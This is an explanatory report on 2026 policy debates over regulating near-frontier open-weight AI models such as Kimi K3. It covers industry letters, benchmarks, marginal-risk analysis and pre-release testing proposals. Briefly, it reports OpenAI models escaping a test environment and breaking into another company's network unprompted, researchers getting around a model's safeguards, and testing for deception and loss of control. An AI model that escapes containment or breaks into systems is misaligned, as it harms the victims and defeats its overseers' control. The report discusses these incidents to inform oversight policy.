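# Regulating open-weight AI models near the frontier, and how releases from outside the United States shape the debate

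## What open-weight models are and why the argument sharpened in 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that together determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and change it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service such as a chat app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Because of those releases, an older argument about openness in AI also became a dispute about sanctions and export controls in the second half of 2026.

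A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. They hold much of what the model has learned, and they are stored as an ordinary but very large file. Kimi K3, the model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that set off much of the 2026 debate, is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

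A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer, which returns answers, sets the price, and can alter or retire the model at will. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without sending data to the developer, train it further on private data (fine-tuning), publish the altered version, and keep using an old version for as long as the hardware lasts. Companies build on one another's weights in this way. For example, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that the American coding start-up Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its own coding agent.

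Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI accelerators (specialised chips) for running K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, so few individuals will ever run the full model themselves. Most people who use an open model of this size go through a host, a company that runs the weights on its own machines and sells access. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot.

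"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although people often use them as synonyms. The computer scientist James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". He reserves "open source" for models that meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tooling, and either the training data or an auditable account of it. With only the weights, a researcher can test what a model does but cannot trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it. Standards groups still disagree about how much a developer must disclose for a model to count as open-source. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applies the term to Moonshot's K3 in its title. Willison credits Moonshot with sticking to "open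 weight" in its own materials, yet Gordon quotes a Moonshot press release that calls K3 the company's "most powerful open-source coding model to date". A law that exempts "open-source" models therefore needs to define the term to make clear whether K3 qualifies.

### What publication changes for good

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release, and the developer can no longer see how people use the weights. Every position in the debate has to account for these two facts.

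A developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people hold. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Sharma (2026) points out that anyone with a weight file can copy it and keep it forever. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in 2026. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5, the more restricted model beneath it. Anthropic could end access by taking both offline because customers had no copies, but Moonshot could not carry out an equivalent order for its open-weight model K3.

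The developer of a closed model can still see how it is used and block requests. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card (the developer's technical description) for K3, gives an incidental example of such safeguards. Moonshot ran its in-house coding test, which includes cybersecurity tasks, on rival models. Ten of the 80 tasks triggered what the card calls GPT-5.6 Sol's "cyber guard", and Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13. A firm that runs K3 on its own machines decides whether to add any such guard.

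Some oversight remains, because a host can log and filter requests much as the original developer could. But the host sets its own policies, and users who dislike them can switch to another host or rent chips and run the model themselves.

Several developers now launch a model first and publish its weights later, which leaves them time to change their minds about releasing the weights. Z.ai, another Chinese company, presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and held the weights back until August 28. The model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and the company wanted to harden it first, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The French company Mistral planned about three weeks of testing for its Large 4 model with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter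 text output model*.

### The frontier and the models near it

The frontier is the capability level of the strongest publicly available models at a given date. Mythos 5 did not count when K3 launched, because Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations. A near-frontier model matches the frontier of a few months to about a year earlier. Both terms depend on the date, so a model can go from frontier to near-frontier, and then to neither, without any change to its weights.

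Four open-weight models released in the second half of 2026 show what "near-frontier" covers. The scores below come from Amazon (2026), which tested its new model, Ergo, against open and closed rivals. Each score is the percentage of software tasks a model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Developer | Launched | Weights available | DeepSWE (public test) | AI SWE (Amazon's private test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
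| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | October 23 | by November 5 | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 1 | December 1 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | August 14 | August 28 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October 6 | by October 29 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed, current generation | none | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed, current generation | none | 71.2 | 80.8 |
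| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, US | closed, previous generation | none | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, US | closed, previous generation | none | 60.1 | 40.8 |

On the public test, the two best open models outscore Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the private test, whose tasks Amazon keeps out of training data, the same two models beat the previous generation of closed models but score about 15 to 27 points below the current one. The private test seems the better guide to how near the open models are to the frontier. However, Amazon drew its tasks from its own businesses, which may favor its own model, Ergo, and partly explain Ergo's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. The size of the gap in months depends heavily on the test.

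Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more computing power spent on the last stage of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release a day later. The model scored 55 in October on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight or soon-to-be-open model had ranked so high relative to the frontier before.

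The other three models are Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 and GLM-5.3. Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, or weights, is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Mistral trained its one-trillion-parameter model from scratch in its own European data centres, using 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months. It had planned to publish the weights on October 27, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported their release on October 29. GLM-5.3 has an unusual licence condition. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

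### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta popularised open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. Many Chinese developers built their first models on it, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes that dependence as brief. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and its capability and efficiency shocked investors. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Baidu, a Chinese technology company that had kept its models closed, later began publishing the weights of some flagship models.

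Moonshot followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters. In the United States, OpenAI and Google published smaller open models in this period but kept their most capable systems closed. On July 15, 2026, the US start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model, Inkling, which it trained partly on data generated by an earlier Kimi model.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day, July 16, and published the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), because its network contains 896 specialised parts, or "experts", and activates only 16 at a time.

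Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Gordon compares the output price with $50 for Claude Fable 5, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 is expensive for a Chinese model but cheaper than Claude Fable 5, the American model it most resembles.

In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed Claude Fable 5, with mixed results against GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 led Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, but Moonshot discloses that Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Outside rankings are much the same. K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, fourth in the world, and ranked first on a web development leaderboard, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class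 Model*. Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model at Fable's level until early 2027.

The licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* sets out in full, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model for free, subject to a few conditions. The main condition applies when a company or any of its affiliates sells access to language models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the models. If the group's combined revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

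A second condition, carried over from K2's licence, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to access through Moonshot or the hosts it certifies. The licence requires users to obey applicable law but does not otherwise restrict how they use the model. It gives Moonshot a claim on the income of large hosts but does little to restore the company's ability to see how people use K3.

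Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the weights. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a company draw on computing power others have already built. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its own paid API has since tripled.

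### Why the dispute grew in the summer of 2026

K3 arrived just after the US government had tightened controls on American closed models. It had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of illicit distillation, meaning that they had trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Moonshot was about to give away K3, which scored a little below Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. Gordon saw that the release could lead the US either to loosen controls to keep American companies ahead or to take harsher measures against Chinese developers.

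By early September, Sharma writes, the Trump administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's trade with the United States, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an industry letter against broad restrictions. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the country's most advanced models.

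Proposals for governments fall into four broad groups. The first would let developers release open-weight models without restrictions. The second would require testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed and regardless of where it was made. The third would restrict models by country of origin, mainly those from China. The fourth would leave published weights alone and regulate what goes into making them, chiefly advanced chips and the outputs of American models.

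## The case for leaving open release free

Supporters of free open release want developers to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and everyone else to stay free to use weights already published. Few oppose all rules. They would regulate particular users, hosts and uses, and would restrict publication only after a government had shown that publication itself does serious harm. American companies set out this position in two letters, issued two days apart in July 2026, which make different requests.

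### The two letters of July 2026

The Little Tech Association, a newly formed group of American startups, wrote to the Trump administration about access to Chinese models on July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Reports had suggested that officials might ban the models, though a White House official called this "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Nearly 200 startups backed the letter, whose signatories included the privacy company Proton and the startup investor Y Combinator. Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once and leave the rest paying Anthropic.

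The association asks for detailed rules, not just for Chinese models to be left alone. Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) reproduces its letter, including five principles, in Chinese translation. Under these principles, developers could publish weights unless the government showed both that publication adds a materially greater risk than offering a similar model through a hosted service and that no narrower safeguard would address that risk. Any lasting threshold would need a clear basis in statute and public, objective standards with a time limit.

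The startups accept stricter rules for models from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction when those models are used in government, national security or critical infrastructure. They also accept customer checks, logging and rate limits at companies that host frontier-scale models. But they argue that an American firm should not face stricter rules just for running published Chinese weights on its own machines, with no continuing foreign control or exposure of data. Rules for hosts would reach most users of a model as large as K3, but not a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

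The other letter came out on July 24, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives its full text. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. The companies defend open weights in general, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that they mention neither China nor Moonshot. They ask the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace.

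The list of signatories grew quickly. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) listed 25 on the day of publication. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) put the number at 133 by July 28, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by August 3. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI and Google were missing at first (Fox Business, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*), but both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

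A company could sign the July 24 letter and still favour keeping Chinese models out of the United States. Huxiu's commentator suspects that many signatories would accept this, as long as the government did not set a precedent against open weights in general. But Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, told reporters that banning Chinese open models amounts to banning open models. Masad had a point in July 2026, because nearly all the most capable open-weight models were Chinese.

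Most signatories also stand to gain from open release. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, that Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models a company can offer. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but they do make the number of signatures weak evidence for them. Companies' positions also don't always match their commercial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective, even though his company would supposedly profit most from one.

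### Competition, and what a ban would disrupt

The economic argument is that open weights hold prices down. Any host can sell access to a published model, so its price falls towards the cost of running it, and closed developers lose customers if they charge much more for similar quality. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The Little Tech Association compares a ban to a tax on intelligence that American startups would pay but their foreign competitors would not.

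The more people have built on these models, the more a ban would disrupt. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. A derivative is a model made by altering another, and Qwen's derivatives were the largest such family on the site. Many of them are probably experiments that nobody uses, so the count is better evidence of how widely developers work with Qwen than of how much business depends on it.

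According to Huxiu, Chinese models accounted for more than 30% of the tokens US companies bought through the marketplace OpenRouter every week after February 8, 2026, and for 46% at the peak. People go to OpenRouter to compare models, often on price, so the Chinese share of all American AI use is very likely lower.

People often misquote two figures from investors. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of the startups that pitch to the firm and use open-source models run on Chinese ones. The misquoted version applies that figure to all American startups. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, cited by the Little Tech Association, nearly half of the companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, which may be Chinese, American or European. Huxiu misreports this as reliance on Chinese models.

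A ban on Chinese models would affect some companies more than others. DoorDash, which signed the July 24 letter, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and move routine analytics to cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). A ban would raise its costs. A startup that has further trained a Chinese model on its own data and built a product on it could have to start again.

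Startups that lost access to Chinese models would also have a better substitute now than in July. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, is roughly level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's coding tests. This weakens Doshi's prediction, but not the case against restricting all open-weight models, since such a rule would cover Ergo too.

### Control over data and tools, and outside scrutiny

Users who hold a model's weights do not depend on its developer. They can even run the model offline, as the Open Source Initiative points out in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. The Little Tech Association says organisations such as rural hospitals, factories and defence suppliers need this control because they handle medical records, industrial data or login credentials that they do not want to send to another company.

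The US government strengthened this argument when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A group of senators warned in an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that "ad hoc and unpredictable" limits on American models give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open weights.

Some of the benefits in this category have little to do with models near the frontier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points to cars and rescue drones, which cannot wait tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant server and so need a model on board. That is a good reason to protect small open-weight models, but it has no bearing on a rule that covers only models the size of K3. Self-hosting also takes skill. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future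 Generations, notes that closed providers sell security tools, compliance support and infrastructure along with the model, while an organisation using open weights must build these itself or assemble them from other suppliers.

Supporters also argue that published weights let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or hidden. The July 24 signatories compare this to open-source software, where many programmers can read and repair the code. The Open Source Initiative adds that US restrictions on Chinese weights would make it harder for American researchers and government evaluators to examine models that the rest of the world would still be using.

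The comparison with software holds only in part. James Landay's distinction between open distribution and open source implies that researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data can observe a behaviour but not trace it to its cause. Repairs also spread unreliably, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot make everyone who has a copy install a corrected one. Brookings overstates the contrast when it writes that only people inside the companies examine the inner workings of closed models, since developers can give outside testers special access. Open weights, however, let anyone examine a model without the developer's permission. Whether this also helps defenders more than attackers is a separate dispute, and Amodei rejects the July 24 letter's claims about it.

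### Independence for countries without a frontier lab

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, and open weights give them some protection against being cut off from foreign ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, describes a growing demand for "AI sovereignty". Few governments expect to build everything themselves, but they want enough control to act in their own interests. They try to get it by combining guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity at home, including modified foreign open-weight models. When the US government blocked access to Fable 5, the main reaction abroad was concern that Washington had a "kill switch". A government cannot block access in this way to a model whose weights are already stored in another country.

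Countries were acting on this reasoning before 2026. In November 2025 Mozilla, Mistral and dozens of other organisations, many of them European, signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models across Africa, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

The same think tank doubts that this amounts to independence. It argues that a European government that replaces an American service with Qwen has swapped one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder in one respect, because Alibaba cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. However, a country that has K3 has no right to its successors, which Beijing could bar from export. It also needs chips to run the model, and the EU has 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% for the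 United States.

The sovereignty argument therefore seems strongest for the many tasks that an older or weaker model does well enough. Stanford FSI expects that countries will still want frontier models for a few demanding purposes, and open weights can meet that need only while they stay close to the frontier. The memo also finds that debates about sovereignty rarely consider large cross-border harms such as cyberattacks, which many governments regard as remote. A release that makes Singapore less dependent on Washington gives the same capability to everyone else, including people who would use it against Singapore.

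### Should governments pay for open models?

Companies may release too few open-weight models, even if these benefits are real. A developer that publishes its weights pays for the training, and other hosts can then sell the same model. Moonshot tries to recover some of that money from large hosts through its licence for K3. Some supporters of openness want public money to cover more of the cost, while others ask only that governments not interfere.

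The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed the spread of American open-weight models. It left the decision to publish with developers, and most of the help it proposed was indirect, such as better access to computing power for startups and academics. That same month, a group of senators objected to the policy, arguing that restricting such models would be another way to slow China's progress (Axios, 2025).

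Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to go much further. The main proposal is an advance market commitment, a government promise to pay for a product that does not yet exist if it meets published criteria, in this case for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Hedlin thinks the sum would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also proposes that federal agencies favour secure American open-weight models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and that closed developers consider selling American open-weight labs the right to train on their models' outputs.

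Hedlin's reasons differ from those in the letters. Hedlin agrees that users can often easily strip the safeguards from open weights and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. But Hedlin argues that Chinese models will spread anyway, and would rather have American laboratories develop and share safer methods for open-weight models. Hedlin also expects talks with China to go better if both countries have frontier open-weight models, because both governments would then accept comparable limits. If only China made such models, a US proposal to regulate them could look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

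The safety criterion is the weak point. Hedlin wants safeguards that users cannot easily remove, but the Centre for Future Generations says the methods for building them are at an early stage and not guaranteed to withstand a determined adversary. A government could end up paying for performance and accepting whatever safeguards were available. The need for so much money is also less clear than it was in September, now that Amazon has released Ergo. A company that also sells cloud computing may have enough reason to fund such a model itself, although a startup like Reflection or Poolside may not.

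Other supporters prefer milder measures. The Centre for Future Generations would direct part of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, without direct subsidies and without requiring agencies to choose an open model when a closed one is clearly better. Brookings mainly wants the government to avoid rules that favour closed models. It asks for no public funding and expects open-weight companies to earn money from hosting, adaptation and agents. Support for American open models extends beyond those who would leave release free. In a letter published by his office, Senator Cotton proposes barring all federal contractors from using Chinese AI and, in the same paragraph, urges the government to nurture an open AI ecosystem at home.

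### The marginal-risk test

The decision to restrict a release depends on its harms as well as its benefits, and supporters of open release judge those harms by marginal risk, meaning how much harm open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that policymakers should use this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For example, a model's description of how to obtain a dangerous pathogen is little evidence of marginal risk until someone checks whether a search engine would have given the same help.

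Their framework has six steps, which are applied below to one of the cases they worked through, the automated discovery of software flaws, with some later evidence added.

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom. Here, criminals use an open-weight model to search common software for unknown flaws and then break into the systems that run it.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already use fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes. They can also misuse closed models, as in an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, in which attackers used AI agents.
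3. Establish the defences that exist without open models. Software companies run fuzzers too, pay outsiders to report flaws, and issue patches. Developers of closed models monitor requests and ban accounts.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this. The most direct test would give similar teams the same targets, some with an open-weight model, some with a closed model and its safeguards, and some with ordinary tools only. The difference in how many working attacks they produce would be an estimate of the marginal risk.
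5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. A software company can run the same model on its own code and repair the flaws first, but many organisations install patches late or never.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain. The analysis may assume, for example, that defenders have models at least as good as the attackers' and that finding flaws is what holds attackers back.

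Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low in 2024, partly because defenders could use the same tools. The same framework led them to a very different result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators had made such images much easier to produce, and existing defences did little to stop them. The group also reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to show how much risk open models added overall.

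The test also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release, and the Little Tech Association would write that burden into policy. This is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected, but less so for weights, because by the time a government has proof of harm, the model will have spread too widely to be recalled.

### What the NTIA recommended, and what has changed

The US government adopted a similar test in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future. It advised the government to leave publication unrestricted for now and monitor the risks.

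Under the NTIA's monitoring plan, agencies would collect evidence through research, audits and developer disclosures, compare it with indicators and thresholds for particular risks, and act if the evidence warranted it, possibly by restricting access to weights. The NTIA set no numerical trigger and left the thresholds to later work. It would change its advice if evidence showed that the marginal risk of open weights had become serious enough to outweigh their benefits. It also regarded the lag between closed and open models as useful warning time, because officials could study a new capability in a closed model before it appeared in a model anyone could download.

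The evidence on capability has changed considerably since the report came out, when the strongest open-weight model was Meta's week-old Llama 3.1. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's testing body, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability, as Hedlin reports. That month, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so, according to the senators' August letter. If the lag stays that short, weights with comparable skills could be available for download within about a year of the incident.

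Evidence of harm has changed less. The Centre for Future Generations cites reports that criminals use general-purpose models whose safeguards they have bypassed, and notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. This shows that misuse happens, but not how much more the criminals gained than they would have from closed models or older tools, which is the comparison that step four of the framework requires.

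The NTIA's own reasoning now supports close monitoring much more strongly than it did in 2024, but the case for restriction still lacks the direct comparison that would support it. Officials also have only four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent of a closed model appears, which is little time to test the closed model, agree on what the result means and put a rule into force. The thresholds that the NTIA left for later would have to be set in advance.

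### When many small steps add up

Critics of the marginal-risk test object that a regulator who judges releases one at a time can approve them all and still allow a large total increase in risk. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than what people can already download, and once released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a regulator accepted any release that added no more than ten points on some scale of dangerous capability, five releases could each pass and together add fifty points.

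Amazon's public coding test can stand in for such a scale, although it measures ordinary programming. Of the four open-weight models in that comparison, GLM-5.3 was released first and scored 69.5. Mistral Large 4 followed with a lower score of 59.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro then raised the best score to 77.9, and Ergo, at 74.2, did not improve on it. Two of the four developers could truthfully have said that their release made no difference on this measure, and Moonshot, which developed Kimi, could have called its own contribution modest, but the best score available to anyone with enough hardware still rose by 8.4 points in about ten weeks.

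The objection applies more to how people now use the framework than to the original framework itself. Kapoor and colleagues compared a world with open models to one without them, so their baseline excludes earlier open releases. In the debate over K3, people usually compare one new model with all the models already out. Returning to the original baseline would not fully solve the problem, because closed models also count as existing tools and improve every few months. If open models stayed half a year behind closed ones, each open release could seem to add little, even as both kinds became far more capable.

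Supporters can reply that defences also improve, because companies patch flaws and use the new models to find more of them. Damage therefore need not rise as much as the capabilities attackers can download. That may be true, but testing one release at a time cannot show whether it is. A regulator would need to choose a fixed date, such as July 2024, and assess every few months how much more harm a person could do than on that date, given everything now freely available and the defences now in place. The NTIA's proposed portfolio of indicators could have served this purpose.

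Supporters of unrestricted open release could accept a fixed baseline and keep much of their case, because they could still ask for evidence of harm before any restriction. But they could no longer argue that a release is harmless because an equally capable model is already available for download.

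## The case for testing every sufficiently capable model before release

Supporters of testing before release want one rule for every model above a set level of capability, wherever its developer is based and whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Testers would check how much a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, and whether people can keep it under control. Models below that level would be exempt, including open-weight models from China.

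A testing rule would shift the burden of producing evidence. The Little Tech Association wants the government to show that publishing a model's weights adds serious risk before restricting publication. Under a testing rule, the developer would have to let testers look for that risk before publishing the weights.

### Four proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, which he considers equally dangerous whether or not that government publishes the weights. To address this, he proposes chip controls and action against distillation.

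Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. Openness matters to these risks because developers cannot monitor or recall published weights. Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would also determine whether a particular open model adds risk, which Amodei does not want anyone to assume in advance.

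Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly in testing. But in a June statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set by statute.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The new body would choose benchmarks that define a "Frontier-class" model. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis writes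 that the framework "could" apply to open and closed models from any country, and would exempt everything below the frontier.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would also require models to pass tests before entering the market, and would continue testing them after release. If later tests revealed a flaw, the government could take the model off the market. The article describes a consensus in industry and government for this kind of testing. It cites the Great American AI Act, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would oversee a network of auditors.

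The text of that proposal supports a weaker claim. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would write CAISI into law and give it a role in evaluating AI systems from the US and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would also license private auditors, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains. These auditors would judge whether a large developer's safety procedures adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Companies would have to disclose their testing but would not need government approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

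Obernolte introduced one part of the draft as a bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, license the auditors. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at deployment, including the results of any risk assessments made under their safety frameworks. Only the largest developers, by revenue and spending, would need the licensed auditors, who would report at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. None of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

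Testing has broad support, but there is much less agreement that a model should have to pass. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised Hassabis's idea. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an emerging industry consensus that outside parties with some link to government should test powerful systems. Anthropic has proposed something similar.

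### How a test would work for open weights

None of these proposals describes the procedure for open weights in much detail, but their common elements imply most of it. The developer would submit the model, since nobody else has the weights before publication. Testers would need either a copy of the weights or enough access to alter the model and run it with their own tools.

Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch, GLM-5.3's after 14 days and Mistral Large 4's after 23. A full 30-day review starting at launch would have delayed these releases by 19, 16 and 7 days. A developer could avoid the delay by submitting the model before launch.

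The proposals broadly agree on three risks to test for:

- **Cyberattacks.** UK AISI gives models 70 tests of narrow skills, as Clark describes, and also places them in simulated networks where they must chain many skills into a complete intrusion. The simulated networks matter because a model can do well on single steps and still fail to carry out an attack.
- **Biological weapons.** Testers would ask whether a model gives useful help that a person could not easily find elsewhere. Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage here, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.
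- **Loss of control.** Hassabis suggests looking for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safety restrictions.

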